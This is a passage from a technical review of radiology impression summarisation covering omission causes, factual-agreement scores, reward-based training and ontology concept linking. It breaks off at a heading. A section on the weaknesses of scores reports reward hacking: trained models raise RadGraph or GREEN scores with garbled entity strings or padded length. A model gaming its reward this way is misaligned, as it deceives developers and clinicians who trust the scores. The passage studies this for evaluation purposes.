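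An experiment in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* supports this explanation. It compared two versions of one image model, MedGemma-4B. One was trained with a single image as input, while the other also received further views, the reason for the examination, the technique and any earlier examinations. Each then wrote 3,955 impressions without the extra context. The version trained without context used a comparison word in 43.8% of its impressions, against 25.8% for the other version. Apparently a model that receives earlier examinations during training can learn to connect comparison words with them, and uses fewer when there are none. The word list is crude, though, because it includes "increased" and "developing", which can describe a single image. The experiment also changed several inputs at once, so the earlier examinations may not account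 for the whole difference.

Li and colleagues changed the model's internal vectors instead of its training. They took pairs of reports that differed only in whether they referred to the past, extracted a common direction from the differences between the paired vectors, and pushed the model away from that direction while it wrote. A classifier's average score for false comparisons fell by only a fifth, from 0.237 to 0.189, but the generated impressions agreed better with the references on which of 14 observations were present. If comparison wording can become rarer without any loss of clinical content, it must be partly a matter of style.

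Text summarisers need a more careful test than a word count, because the findings they summarise often contain genuine comparisons, such as an effusion that "has resolved". The developer should select reports in which neither the findings nor the background mentions an earlier examination, and count the drafts that contain a comparison anyway. The same method works for calls and recommendations. If the rate in the drafts is close to the rate in the radiologists' impressions for such reports, the model is probably reproducing its training data. Retraining it on impressions with the unsupported sentences removed would confirm this. Li and colleagues warn against removing every comparison, because the model could then no longer describe real change.

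### What the radiologist knew

Radiologists decide what to include in an impression partly based on what the referring doctor asked, what earlier examinations showed and how their colleagues write. A model that receives only the findings has to include what is usually included for patients with similar findings, even if the doctor wants to know about this patient's ribs after a fall.

When Trienes and colleagues added the background section to the input and retrained their models, most of the abstractive summarisers improved on both public collections, but the extractive ones did not. This makes sense if the background mainly helps a model decide what to write about. However, the improvement was in automatic scores, and nobody checked whether the drafts had fewer omissions.

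The experiment with MedGemma-4B, another model that works from images, shows that the timing matters. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how well the findings in its impressions agreed with those in the test set's reference impressions.

| | Used without context | Used with context |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without context | 52.7 | 52.6 |
| Trained with context | 51.6 | 57.1 |

Context helped only when the model had it both in training and in use. For the version trained with context, adding the reason for the examination to the images raised the score from 53.4 to 55.0. Adding earlier examinations, when the technique was already included, raised it from 55.9 to 57.1. A hospital that adds the background section to the input of a summariser fine-tuned without it may therefore gain nothing. A large language model that works from a prompt can probably use a background section without being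 trained to, but the experiment did not test such a model.

Local habit is harder to supply because it isn't written in the report. *Case-matched retrieval improves textual alignment of LLM-generated radiology impressions* gives an example from CT scans for clots in the lungs. The radiologist's impression had two points, no acute embolism and no acute findings. Without examples, GPT-4o wrote five, including old calcified nodules in the lungs and a normal aorta. When the prompt contained impressions from ten similar cases, GPT-4o reproduced the radiologist's two points word for word. The model needed no more medical knowledge, only the information that this hospital doesn't list harmless findings in such impressions.

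To find out whether a summariser uses the clinical question, researchers can keep the findings fixed and change the question, for example from suspected pneumonia to a suspected rib fracture. If the findings allow an answer to the new question but the draft stays the same, the model is not using the question. To find out which omissions no summariser could avoid, researchers can ask a second radiologist to write an impression from exactly the text the model receives. An omission that the radiologist also makes is weak evidence against the model.

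### Identical findings with different impressions

Missing context can make the training data look inconsistent. Trienes and colleagues found that 14,596 of their 122,500 MIMIC-CXR training reports (11.9%) have a findings section that appears word for word in at least one other report. These reports have only 1,036 distinct impressions between them. The table gives the three most frequent of these findings sections, followed by the three whose impressions vary most. All six describe a normal chest.

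| Findings (condensed) | Reports | Distinct impressions | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No consolidation, effusion or pneumothorax; heart outline normal; no free air under the diaphragm | 1,141 | 26 | 0.12 |
| Heart size and lung vessels normal; lungs clear; no acute bone abnormality | 1,033 | 34 | 0.11 |
| Lungs clear; no effusion or pneumothorax; heart outline unremarkable | 753 | 47 | 0.20 |
| Heart size normal; lungs appear clear; bones within normal limits | 25 | 2 | 0.99 |
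| Lungs clear; no pneumothorax; bones and soft tissues unremarkable | 25 | 2 | 0.94 |
| Lungs well expanded and clear; heart outline normal | 23 | 15 | 0.92 |

Entropy here measures how evenly the reports are spread across impressions. It is 0 if they all have the same impression and 1 if every impression is equally common.

Suppose the same findings text occurs with several impressions in proportions p₁, p₂, …, and the model assigns them probabilities q₁, q₂, …. The average loss is −(p₁ log q₁ + p₂ log q₂ + …), which is lowest when each q equals the corresponding p. Even a perfectly trained model can therefore only reproduce the proportions, and a decoder that selects the most probable impression will tend to return the most common one every time. If 25 reports share a findings text but have two different impressions among them, an entropy of 0.99 means a split of 14 to 11. A model that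 always returns the more common impression will differ from the reference in 11 of the 25 cases, however long it trains.

In that example the difference is harmless, because one impression reports no acute cardiopulmonary disease and the other reports no acute disease. But one of the 1,033 reports with clear lungs and no effusion has an impression that describes improving collapse at both lung bases and shrinking effusions, perhaps because the radiologist inserted standard text for the findings and forgot to edit it. Another of these reports has an impression that rules out a displaced rib fracture and suggests special rib views if concern remains, which makes sense if the patient had an injury that the findings don't mention.

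Trienes and colleagues suspect a more serious effect when nearly all copies share one impression. The model may learn a kind of "majority vote" and then fail to react when a report differs slightly from the standard text. They did not test this idea, but it would explain some omissions, since the most common impressions in MIMIC-CXR are only four or five tokens long and state that nothing is wrong.

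Two other sources describe behaviour that duplicated reports could explain. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, one clot-removal report described a small bleed that stopped by itself. None of the models' summaries mentioned the bleed, and they stated that there had been no complication. In *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, a radiologist reviewed 100 reports that a model had written from chest X-ray images and noticed that they often used the same stock sentences. This was one reader's impression of one model, and neither case shows that duplicated reports caused the behaviour.

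An easy way to test this idea is to replace "no pneumothorax" with "small right apical pneumothorax" in one of the standard texts, add the same finding to an unusually worded normal report, and run the summariser on both. If the draft leaves out the pneumothorax only for the standard text, the model has probably memorised that text as a whole. Retraining the model with most of the duplicates removed would show whether they are the cause.

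### Details attached to the wrong finding

A draft can also combine two true statements into a false one. In an example from Trienes and colleagues' instructions to annotators, the radiologist described widened airways in both lower lungs, with improvement only in the nearby consolidation. The draft stated that the airways and the consolidation had both improved. A check for invented terms would miss this error because each word in the statement has a source in the report.

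A pointer-generator network can get laterality wrong because its copying step adds up the attention on every occurrence of a word. Suppose the network is about to write the side of an effusion, and the findings mention "left" once, for the effusion, and "right" three times, for other things. The network puts 0.40 of its attention on "left" and 0.15 on each "right". The three smaller amounts add up to 0.45, so the network writes "right", even though "left" had the most attention of any single word. Current language models have no separate copying step, but they still use attention to choose between competing words, so a report that keeps switching sides could plausibly cause the same error in them.

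Clot-removal reports often switch between sides and vessels because the operator examines several arteries before and after treatment. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* used 1,900 German reports for training and 100 for testing, and radiologists compared summaries from the four best models with the original findings. Naming the wrong side accounted for nearly half of the hallucinations, and naming the wrong vessel for another 31%. The researchers attribute these errors to repeated mentions of sides and vessels in the reports. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not compare reports that mention one side with reports that mention both.

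If summaries give the wrong side mainly when the report mentions both sides, the model is attaching details to the wrong finding. If the error is just as common when the report mentions only one side, the model is more likely to be following a habit from training. Another test is to swap "left" and "right" throughout the findings and check that every side in the summary changes too. The developer has to choose reports that still make sense after the swap, since the left lung has no middle lobe and a liver on the left would itself be a finding.

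### How much added knowledge could fix

Ontologies supply medical knowledge, so it matters how many errors come from a lack of it. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim et al., 2025) compared seven general language models with four that had extra training in medicine. The median share of answers without hallucinations was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. The general models included some of the most capable systems of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and several well-known medical models are adapted from much smaller ones. The result therefore doesn't prove that medical training does harm, but it does show that such training can't make up for weaker general ability.

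Two further results suggest that missing facts were not the main problem. Prompting Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 87.6% to over 97% without adding medical information. Physicians who examined the remaining errors across models attributed 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or time rather than gaps in knowledge. If impressions had the same mix of errors, added knowledge could fix at most about a third of the errors that remained after better prompting.

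Nobody knows whether Kim and colleagues' results apply to writing an impression, where the facts are already in the input, because none of the tasks involved writing one. The tasks tested medical reasoning and the retrieval of biomedical information, including made-up exam questions and the recall of a paper's title from its database number. The researchers also had models put the events in 20 published case reports in order, which is somewhat closer to summarisation. The models generally got the order right but left out important events, such as a drug given to a patient with a torn coronary artery. The drug was in the text, so the model did not need an outside source to include it.

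The causes described above suggest a similar limit for ontologies. A vocabulary can supply synonyms and help a program notice when a summary has switched left and right, but it doesn't record what the referring doctor asked, whether an opacity is new or whether anyone made a telephone call. Before building an ontology into a summariser, a developer could check a sample of the summariser's errors to see whether a concept record contains the information that would have prevented each one.

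## Scoring factual agreement and training a model on the score

Developers need an automatic way to detect factual errors in thousands of drafts, and word overlap doesn't do this reliably. In the pair of drafts that Zhang and colleagues published, the one that wrongly denied a pneumothorax scored 0.77 on ROUGE-L, a word-overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1, while the correct one scored 0.44. Several newer scores instead compare facts extracted from a draft and its reference. Developers also train summarisers to maximise such scores, so flaws in a score can carry over to the summariser.

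### Extracting facts with CheXpert

Zhang and colleagues extracted facts with the CheXpert labeller, a program that analyses the grammar of each sentence and applies hand-written rules to decide whether 14 observations are present, such as a pneumothorax or an enlarged heart. Its labels agreed closely with those of radiologists, with an overall F1 above 95%. If the labeller fills in m variables for the reference impression and the same m for the draft, the draft's factual accuracy is

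s = (number of variables with the same value in both) / m

The made-up example below uses five yes/no variables.

| Text | Pneumothorax | Effusion | Pneumonia | Lung congestion | Enlarged heart | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: "Pneumothorax. Pleural effusion." | yes | yes | no | no | no | |
| "No pneumothorax. Pleural effusion." | **no** | yes | no | no | no | 4/5 |
| "Pleural effusion." | **no** | yes | no | no | no | 4/5 |
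| "Pneumothorax. Pleural effusion. Pneumonia." | yes | yes | **yes** | no | no | 4/5 |
| "Normal chest." | **no** | **no** | no | no | no | 3/5 |

The score drops by the same amount whether a draft denies the pneumothorax, leaves it out or invents a pneumonia, although a doctor might respond very differently to each error. The draft "Normal chest" gets 3/5, because most observations are absent in most patients. A draft that puts the pneumothorax on the wrong side gets full marks, because no variable records the side. A draft that calls the pneumothorax "possible" also gets full marks, because Zhang and colleagues counted uncertain observations as present.

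To compare whole systems, they used factual F1 instead of the average of s. For each observation, they counted over all test reports how often the summariser correctly reported it (TP), invented it (FP) or missed it (FN), and calculated

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose 30 of 1,000 reference impressions mention a pneumothorax. A summariser that never mentions one is right about this observation in 97% of cases, but its F1 is 0. A summariser that reports 20 of the 30 and adds 5 false ones has an F1 of 40/55, or 73 out of 100. Factual F1 averages the F1 scores for all observations, so a rare one counts as much as a common one. Because the scores for very rare observations varied too much between training runs, Zhang and colleagues dropped those present in under 3% of the validation reports. They also dropped two ambiguous observations. This left nine observations for one hospital and eight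 for the other, so the score ignores some findings.

Many later papers replace the rules with CheXbert, a neural network that labels the same 14 observations. Some of these papers average the score over only five observations, so two published "CheXbert F1" scores may not be comparable. A newer labeller, SRR-BERT, has 55 labels. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026), which is about generating reports from images, uses both labellers.

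### Comparing entities and relations with RadGraph

RadGraph is a collection of chest X-ray reports in which radiologists marked the clinically relevant words (entities) and the links between them (relations). *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, 2022) built a score on it, using a neural network trained on 500 of these reports, with 14,579 entities and 10,889 relations. An entity is either a body part or an observation, and the network labels each observation as present, absent or uncertain. A relation means that one entity modifies another, that an observation is located at a body part, or that one observation suggests another.

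In its simplest form, the score is the F1 between the labelled entities of the draft and those of the reference. One example in the paper describes an increased opacity in the right lower lobe, a suspected infection and no pneumothorax. RadGraph extracts seven entities: "increased", "opacity", "right", "lower", "lobe", "infection" and "pneumothorax", the last labelled as absent. If a draft has "left" instead of "right", six of its seven entities match, and the score is 2 × 6 / (7 + 7), or 86 out of 100. A draft that reports the pneumothorax as present also gets 86. RadGraph can therefore detect a wrong side, which CheXpert cannot, but it gives both errors the same weight.

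A second version also requires agreement on whether each entity has a relation, but not on which entity it relates to. Suppose the reference describes a small effusion and a large pneumothorax, and the draft swaps the two sizes. The words, labels and presence of relations are the same, so both versions give the draft a full score. A third version compares the complete relations and detects the error.

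RadGraph also penalises harmless rewording. In an example from *FactReranker* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), the reference states that there is no evidence of an acute cardiopulmonary process. A draft with "abnormality" instead of "process" scores 67, and "Normal chest radiographic examination" scores 0, although most doctors would act on all three in the same way. RaTEScore, a later measure, reduces this problem by matching synonyms, and also gives more weight to entities that matter for the diagnosis.

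CheXbert and RadGraph both learned mainly from chest X-ray reports, but Chen and colleagues also applied RadGraph to CT and MRI reports, because CheXbert's chest observations don't fit them. The larger version of BART had a RadGraph score of 43.0 on chest X-rays but only 15.9 on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. The CT summaries were probably worse, since ROUGE fell too, but RadGraph may also have extracted facts less reliably. Only one radiologist had checked its output on the new reports, and did so qualitatively. Xie and colleagues didn't report either score for the Indiana chest X-rays, because they considered both extractors ineffective there.

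The two scores can also rank summarisers differently. *Overview of the RadSum23 Shared Task* (Delbrouck, Varma and colleagues, 2023) compared systems from 11 teams. On chest X-ray reports from Stanford, the team KnowLab scored higher than shs-nlp on RadGraph (40.0 to 38.4) but lower on CheXbert (67.2 to 69.0). On the Boston reports, KnowLab scored lower on RadGraph and higher on CheXbert. A small lead on either score is therefore weak evidence that a summariser makes fewer errors.

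### Entailment checks and judge models

Some scores use an entailment model like RadNLI. One of them, which Delbrouck and colleagues call factENTNLI, first looks for each medical entity of the draft in the reference. It then finds the reference sentence most similar to the draft sentence that contains the entity, and gives no credit if the two contradict. This catches "no pneumothorax" where the reference reports one. But the check can fail if it compares the wrong reference sentence, and the entailment model also makes mistakes.

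A developer can also use a language model as a judge, giving it both texts and asking it to list the errors, usually by type and severity. GREEN, a widely used judge from 2024, lists significant and insignificant errors and calculates a score from the list. RadFact uses a language model to check each sentence of the draft against the reference. Such judges are more flexible than a labeller because they can handle paraphrases and facts outside a fixed list, but they are slower and more expensive, and their answers can vary between runs.

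*CRIMSON* uses a judge that weights findings by urgency. An urgent finding counts 1, one that changes treatment but isn't urgent counts 0.5, a minor one counts 0.25, and a harmless or expected one counts 0. Unless it is negative, the score is

(credit for findings in both texts − weight of invented findings) / weight of all findings in the reference

Suppose the pneumothorax in the five-variable example is urgent, with a weight of 1, and the effusion and the invented pneumonia have a weight of 0.5 each. The draft that leaves out the pneumothorax now scores 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, and the one that adds a pneumonia scores (1.5 − 0.5)/1.5, or 0.67. The draft that puts the pneumothorax on the wrong side gets a credit of 0.67 for it instead of 1, and scores 0.78. A draft that denies the pneumothorax still scores no worse than one that omits it, because CRIMSON ignores statements that something is normal.

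### Checking against the findings

A more basic limitation is that nearly all these scores compare the draft with the reference impression, so they can reward unsupported details that the radiologist included, such as the "small" effusion, and penalise supported findings that the radiologist left out. An invented telephone call may not lower the score at all, because CheXpert and RadGraph don't extract calls.

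Replacing the reference with the findings doesn't solve the problem by itself. Zhang and colleagues found the CheXpert labeller less accurate on findings sections, where radiologists write in a different style. An F1 score against the findings also penalises a draft for every detail it rightly leaves out. A developer could measure support alone by calculating only precision, the share of the draft's facts that also appear in the findings. The developer would then need a separate check for important omissions.

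*MedVAL* (2025) extends this approach by training language models to compare generated text with its source, including impressions with findings. In one of its examples, the generated text places calcifications in the pulmonary artery instead of the aorta, an error a reader can spot without a reference impression. Comparing text with its source is closer to what a hospital needs, since a new report has no reference impression until the radiologist writes one.

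### Turning a score into a reward

Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train on a score for complete summaries. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a reward and adjusts its weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. For each report, training works as follows.

1. The summariser writes a draft by picking each word at random according to its probabilities. This is the sampled draft.
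2. It writes a second draft by always picking the most probable word. This is the greedy draft.
3. A program calculates the reward r of both drafts.
4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss −(r(sampled) − r(greedy)) × log P(sampled | findings).

If the sampled draft has a factual accuracy of 1.0 and the greedy draft 0.8, the difference is +0.2, and training makes the sampled draft more probable. If the sampled draft scores 0.6, training makes it less probable. Subtracting the greedy draft's reward makes training more stable, since a draft is reinforced only if it scores higher than the model's usual output. Training on the model's own drafts also reduces exposure bias. But the reward applies to the whole draft, so training also raises or lowers the probability of words unrelated to the error.

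A model that trains on a reward alone may start to write badly. The total loss therefore has three parts:

loss = λ₁ × (ROUGE loss) + λ₂ × (factual loss) + λ₃ × (likelihood loss)

The first two terms use the formula in step 4, with ROUGE-L and s as their rewards, respectively, and the third is the ordinary training loss. Zhang and colleagues set λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.97 and λ₃ to 0.03.

With these weights, a draft with a dangerous error can still get a higher reward than a correct one. If the published pair of drafts is scored on the nine variables for Stanford and the labeller makes no mistakes, the draft that denies the pneumothorax has eight variables right, so its combined reward is 0.97 × (0.77 + 0.89), or 1.61. The correct draft gets 0.97 × (0.44 + 1), or 1.40. One wrong variable lowers the factual score by only a ninth of a point, which is less than the difference in ROUGE. Such cases must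 be the exception, since training with the combined reward improved the reporting of pneumothorax overall, but a developer could prevent many of them by giving dangerous errors a larger penalty.

### Results from Stanford and Rhode Island

Zhang and colleagues evaluated the method on 130,850 chest X-ray reports from Stanford and 139,654 from Rhode Island Hospital. They trained on earlier reports and tested on later ones, as a hospital would have to. The baseline was a pointer-generator network trained in the ordinary way, and they added each reward to that training.

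| Training | Stanford ROUGE-L | Stanford factual F1 | Rhode Island ROUGE-L | Rhode Island factual F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 46.6 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 69.3 |
| With ROUGE reward | 49.5 | 63.2 | 55.7 | 73.3 |
| With factual reward | 48.0 | 65.9 | 52.9 | 75.4 |
| With both rewards | 49.3 | 64.5 | 54.7 | 74.8 |

The factual reward raised factual F1 by 10.0 points at Stanford and 6.1 at Rhode Island. The ROUGE reward alone produced about 70% of that gain, although ROUGE scores "pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" almost the same. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on complete drafts, and only two or three points from rewarding the facts.

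One reason may be that the baseline relied heavily on stock phrases. "No significant interval change" appeared in 34% of its Stanford drafts, 24% of those from the model trained with both rewards, and 17% of the radiologists' impressions. For one patient with worsening lung congestion and effusions on both sides, the baseline wrote only that phrase, while the model trained with both rewards reported both problems.

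With both rewards, F1 at Stanford rose from 69.5 to 82.9 for pneumothorax but only from 46.7 to 46.8 for pneumonia. The gains for individual observations varied a lot between training runs, so these differences aren't very informative.

The CheXpert labeller produced both the reward and the test score, so part of the gain could come from the model learning how the labeller assigns labels. For a more independent check, two radiologists ranked three impressions for each of 50 Stanford reports without knowing who or what had written each impression. They also had the full findings, so they could notice unsupported statements even when they matched the reference.

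| Model with both rewards compared with | Factual correctness: better / tied / worse | Overall quality: better / tied / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 31% / 55% / 14% | 48% / 24% / 28% |
| Radiologist's impression | 23% / 49% / 28% | 44% / 17% / 39% |

The radiologists' ranking is good evidence that the new drafts were more accurate than the baseline's, though the radiologists found them less fluent. It is weaker evidence that the new drafts matched human-written impressions, because the sample was small and a ranking doesn't show how many errors remained or how serious they were. The radiologists also didn't rank the model trained with the factual reward alone, which had the highest factual F1.

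### RadGraph rewards

Delbrouck and colleagues used RadGraph as a reward to train a model that writes findings from chest X-ray images. The results don't transfer directly to text summaries, but they show how the choice of reward affects what a model learns. In this study, CheXbert F1 covers five common observations.

| Training on MIMIC-CXR | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph, second version |
|---|---|---|
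| Likelihood only | 44.8 | 20.2 |
| Reward for entities | 59.4 | 32.5 |
| Reward for entities and the presence of a relation | 62.2 | 34.7 |
| Reward for complete relations | 51.4 | 31.6 |

CheXbert was not part of the reward, so its rise is better evidence of improvement than the rise in RadGraph. The strictest reward did worst on CheXbert even though it is the only one that detects swapped details, so a score that detects errors well can be a poor training target. Delbrouck and colleagues suspect that this reward was too hard to satisfy. Only 20.4% of the relations that the model produced under it were fully correct, and it gave no credit for partly correct ones.

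The model with the best results almost stopped expressing uncertainty. It correctly reproduced none of the observations that the radiologists had marked as uncertain, and 30% of the corresponding words came out as definitely present or absent. The model without a reward had reproduced only 3% of these observations, so the reward didn't create the problem, but it didn't fix it either. A shift from "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia" matters just as much in an impression. Paschali and colleagues, who used a judge model on summaries for patients, recommend testing certainty separately because a summary can state the right facts with the wrong degree of certainty.

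For text summaries, the gain from a RadGraph reward looks smaller. Xie and colleagues list a RadGraph score of 48.2 on MIMIC-CXR for a summariser with this reward, compared with 45.1 for BART without it. One team in the RadSum23 competition also tried reinforcement learning to improve factual correctness but did not get satisfactory results.

### Choosing among several drafts

Xie and colleagues looked for a better way to choose among the summariser's outputs, without changing its training. BART can produce ten candidate impressions for the same findings, and the most probable one is often not the most accurate. Always picking the candidate closest to the reference by RadGraph gave an average score of 60.1, against 44.3 for the most probable candidate. A real system can't choose this way because it doesn't have the reference.

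FactReranker therefore predicts which facts the reference would contain. It extracts the RadGraph entities from the findings and uses a second BART model to turn them into the entities a radiologist would probably include in the impression. It then picks the candidate summary whose entities best match this prediction.

| How the system picks one of ten candidates | RadGraph score |
|---|---|
| Highest agreement with the findings | 38.2 |
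| Highest probability | 44.3 |
| Highest agreement with the predicted facts (FactReranker) | 53.2 |
| Highest agreement with the reference (upper limit) | 60.1 |

FactReranker closed more than half of the gap between the usual choice and the upper limit. It also raised CheXbert F1 from 71.0 to 76.4 compared with plain BART, although it didn't use CheXbert to choose among the candidates. But the study used RadGraph both to pick a candidate and to score it, and no radiologist compared the results. The method also can't correct an error that all ten candidates share.

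Selecting drafts by their agreement with the findings favours those that cover as many findings as possible, but the test measured agreement with a short impression. The method's low score therefore doesn't mean that its drafts were less truthful. FactReranker is mainly better at predicting what a radiologist would mention. That should reduce omissions and unwanted additions, but nobody tested whether it reduces hallucinations.

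### Learning the weaknesses of the score

A model trained on a score can learn to raise it without helping the reader, which is known as reward hacking. Delbrouck and colleagues warn that an entity reward on its own would encourage text such as "left lower right base uper opacities pleural cardiopulmonary cardiopulmonary atelectasis", so they combined it with the likelihood loss and with BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by their vectors. *REVA-PO* (2026) describes the same risk in a newer image model and shows a poor, barely readable report that gets a higher RadGraph score than a better one. In that paper, training on RadGraph improved the RadGraph score but gave worse results on other measures than training on BLEU-4, an old measure of word overlap.

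Judge models have weaknesses too. Early experiments for *CheXalign* (2024), also on images, suggested that a model could raise its GREEN score by writing longer reports. *CheXalign* therefore divides the score by the ratio of the draft's length to the reference's whenever the draft is longer, so a draft twice as long as the reference gets half its original score. This discourages padding, but it also penalises a draft that is longer because it includes an important finding the radiologist left out.

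Training that raises one factual score while lowering another is a sign of trouble. In *SDR* (2026), a reward based on the distance between sets raised the CheXbert F1 of impressions written from images from 0.755 to 0.778, but lowered their RadGraph score from 0.224 to 0.160. *EditGRPO* (2025) reports the opposite pattern on the Indiana chest X-rays, where training on RadGraph and RaTEScore cut CheXbert F1, averaged over 14 observations, from 5.3% to 3.6%. Adding CheXbert to the reward fixed this drop with only small losses on the other scores.

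Combining several scores makes each one's weaknesses harder to exploit, but doesn't help with weaknesses they share. If all of them compare drafts with the reference, the model can still learn to add unsupported details that radiologists often write. *RadHiera* (2025) addresses part of this problem in reports written from images, with a reward designed to make the impression consistent with the findings. A similar reward would suit text summarisation well, since the model receives the findings as input. Developers should also keep at least one score out of training to test the model.

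### Agreement with radiologists

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RadEval*, had radiologists mark errors in 624 drafts that models had written from chest X-rays, three for each of 208 reference reports. They then used Kendall's tau to test whether drafts with higher scores had fewer clinically significant errors. Tau ranges from −1 to 1, is 0 if there is no relation, and should be clearly negative for a useful score.

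| Score | Kendall's tau with the number of significant errors |
|---|---|
| GREEN | −0.18 |
| SRR-BERT | −0.13 |
| ROUGE | −0.04 (not significant) |
| RadGraph | −0.01 (not significant) |
| CheXbert | +0.07 |

Even GREEN correlated only weakly with the radiologists' error counts, and drafts with higher CheXbert scores had slightly more errors. This comparison mixes easy and difficult reports, which may explain part of the poor result. When Xu and colleagues compared only drafts of the same report, CheXbert (−0.50) and SRR-BERT (−0.51) correlated well with omissions, but no score correlated significantly with false findings, wrong locations or wrong severities. For impressions alone, BERTScore (−0.23) and ROUGE (−0.22) had the strongest correlations, although these values are uncertain because there were only 60 references. The factual scores may therefore be most useful for finding omissions,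 and a high score does not guarantee that a draft is free of hallucinations.

Newer judge models seem to do better, but the results depend heavily on the test. CRIMSON's scores had correlations of 0.61 to 0.71 with error counts by six radiologists for 50 cases from ReXVal, an older collection. Its developers also worked with radiologists to write 30 difficult test cases that illustrate the principles behind CRIMSON. CRIMSON ranked the drafts correctly in all 30, GREEN in 10, CheXbert in 8 and RadGraph in 5, but the choice of cases makes the perfect result less impressive. *ReEvalMed* (2025) also argues that a high correlation on ReXVal is not enough to show that a score is reliable in practice.

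*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* makes a broader comparison, using error counts from RadEval and radiologists' ratings from RaTE-Eval, which covers nine types of imaging. It also introduces VERT, a judge that prompts the model for an overall accuracy score as well as a list of errors. The figures below are absolute values with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, so higher is better.

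| Judging method | RadEval, error counts | RaTE-Eval, overall ratings |
|---|---|---|
| VERT | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| GREEN | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| GREEN, number of errors only | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| CRIMSON | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| FineRadScore | 0.17 | 0.14 |

CRIMSON did much worse here than in its developers' own test, perhaps partly because they had used the stronger GPT-5.2. Counting errors worked best when the radiologists had also counted errors. When they had given an overall rating instead, it worked worst of the GREEN and VERT methods. Developers should therefore choose a judging method that suits what they want to measure. More reasoning didn't reliably help. With Claude Opus as the judge, GREEN's correlation on RaTE-Eval fell from 0.45 at low reasoning effort to 0.20 at high. A smaller model fine-tuned on RaTE-Eval reached 0.58 there but only 0.19 on RadEval, so a judge that works well on one collection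 may fail on another.

The study also inserted one to three errors of a known type into correct reports. The judges detected most of the invented findings but undercounted omissions when a report had more than one. This seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues' result that scores track omissions best, but they correlated overall scores with the errors in real drafts, whereas this study tested whether a judge could count planted errors.

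The RadEval drafts were generated from images, and the radiologists judged them against references. Impressions summarised from text may contain a different mix of errors, because the model does not have to identify the findings itself. Before relying on any of these scores, a developer should have radiologists check a sample of the summariser's own drafts against the findings and mark the errors, then test whether the score separates good drafts from bad ones.

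## Matching report text to ontology concepts

RadGraph and similar scores compare words, so they penalise a draft for writing "cholelithiasis" where the reference has "gallstones". Concept linking avoids this by replacing both terms with the same identifier. Summarisers that use an ontology also depend on concept linking, so missing a concept or confusing it with another can affect every later step.

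A linker finds candidate phrases, compares them with the terms in an ontology, chooses a concept, discards irrelevant types of concept and records the context. Some linkers order these steps slightly differently. The table shows the steps for the made-up sentence "The left-sided pleural effusion has resolved".

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Find candidate phrases | "left-sided pleural effusion", "pleural effusion", "effusion" |
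| Compare them with ontology terms | "Pleural effusion" and the more general "effusion" |
| Choose a concept | Pleural effusion (C0032227) |
| Check the semantic type | "Disease or Syndrome", so the linker keeps it |
| Attach the context | On the left; no longer present; present at an earlier examination |

### Finding candidate phrases

The simplest linkers look up every short run of words. MacAvaney and colleagues limited these runs to three words when they searched findings for UMLS concepts, so their linker could match "left lower lobe" but not "left lower lobe pneumonia". In *Knowledge Graph Construction and Its Application in Automatic Radiology Report Generation*, Kale, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2022) instead split each sentence into noun phrases. Their program extracts "the right lobe" and "liver" separately from "increased echogenicity in the right lobe of liver", so a later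 step has to reconnect the lobe with its organ.

It isn't always clear where a phrase should begin. *Developing a RadLex-Based Named Entity Recognition Tool for Mining Textual Radiology Reports* (2021) gives the example "right-sided IJ central venous catheter", a line inserted through the neck into a large vein. A radiologist could reasonably mark the whole phrase, "IJ central venous catheter" or just "venous catheter". The shortest version is the most likely to be in an ontology, but it leaves out the side.

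Trained models can find the phrases and their status together. *RadAnnotate* (2026) uses language models to mark body parts and observations in chest reports and label each observation as present, absent or uncertain. The models reached an overall F1 of 87 out of 100. However, the test for each type of entity used only sentences that contained that type, so it did not measure how often the models would wrongly mark that type in sentences without it.

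### Comparing phrases with ontology terms

Georgetown University's *QuickUMLS*, the tool that MacAvaney and colleagues used for UMLS, tolerates small differences in spelling. This kind of matching breaks each phrase into overlapping sequences of, for example, three characters, counting spaces, and calculates the Jaccard ratio:

J = (sequences that occur in both phrases) / (all distinct sequences in the two phrases)

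"Pleural effusion" contains 14 sequences ("ple", "leu", "eur", ..., "ion"). "Pleural effusions" contains the same 14 plus "ons", so J is 14/15, or 0.93, well above the threshold of 0.7 that MacAvaney and colleagues chose. "Twisting" (twi, wis, ist, sti, tin, ing) and "torsion" (tor, ors, rsi, sio, ion) have no sequence in common, so J is 0, and the linker won't match them unless the ontology lists "twisting" as a synonym of "torsion".

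A summariser that MacAvaney and colleagues built on RadLex missed a torsion, probably because the findings described it as twisting, a word RadLex lacked. They accepted only exact matches for RadLex, but approximate matching would not have helped, as the calculation shows.

A high ratio can also be misleading. "Left pleural effusion" and "right pleural effusion" share 16 of 23 sequences, a ratio of 0.696, which is just below the threshold. The plural forms share 17 of 24, or 0.708, which is just above it. If the ontology contained only the right-sided term, the linker could assign it to effusions on the left. A higher threshold would prevent this but would also reject more harmless variants.

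Newer linkers match phrases by meaning instead of spelling. SapBERT, a language model trained on sets of UMLS synonyms, turns each phrase into a vector, and names for the same concept should get similar vectors. *Ontology-Based Concept Distillation for Radiology Report Retrieval and Labeling* (Nützel, Dombrowski and Kainz, 2025) uses SapBERT to link chest X-ray reports to the SNOMED CT part of UMLS. The program embeds each phrase twice, once alone and once with its modifiers, and retrieves the 128 ontology terms with the most similar vectors. Including the modifiers tends to yield a more specific concept than the phrase alone.

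### Choosing one concept

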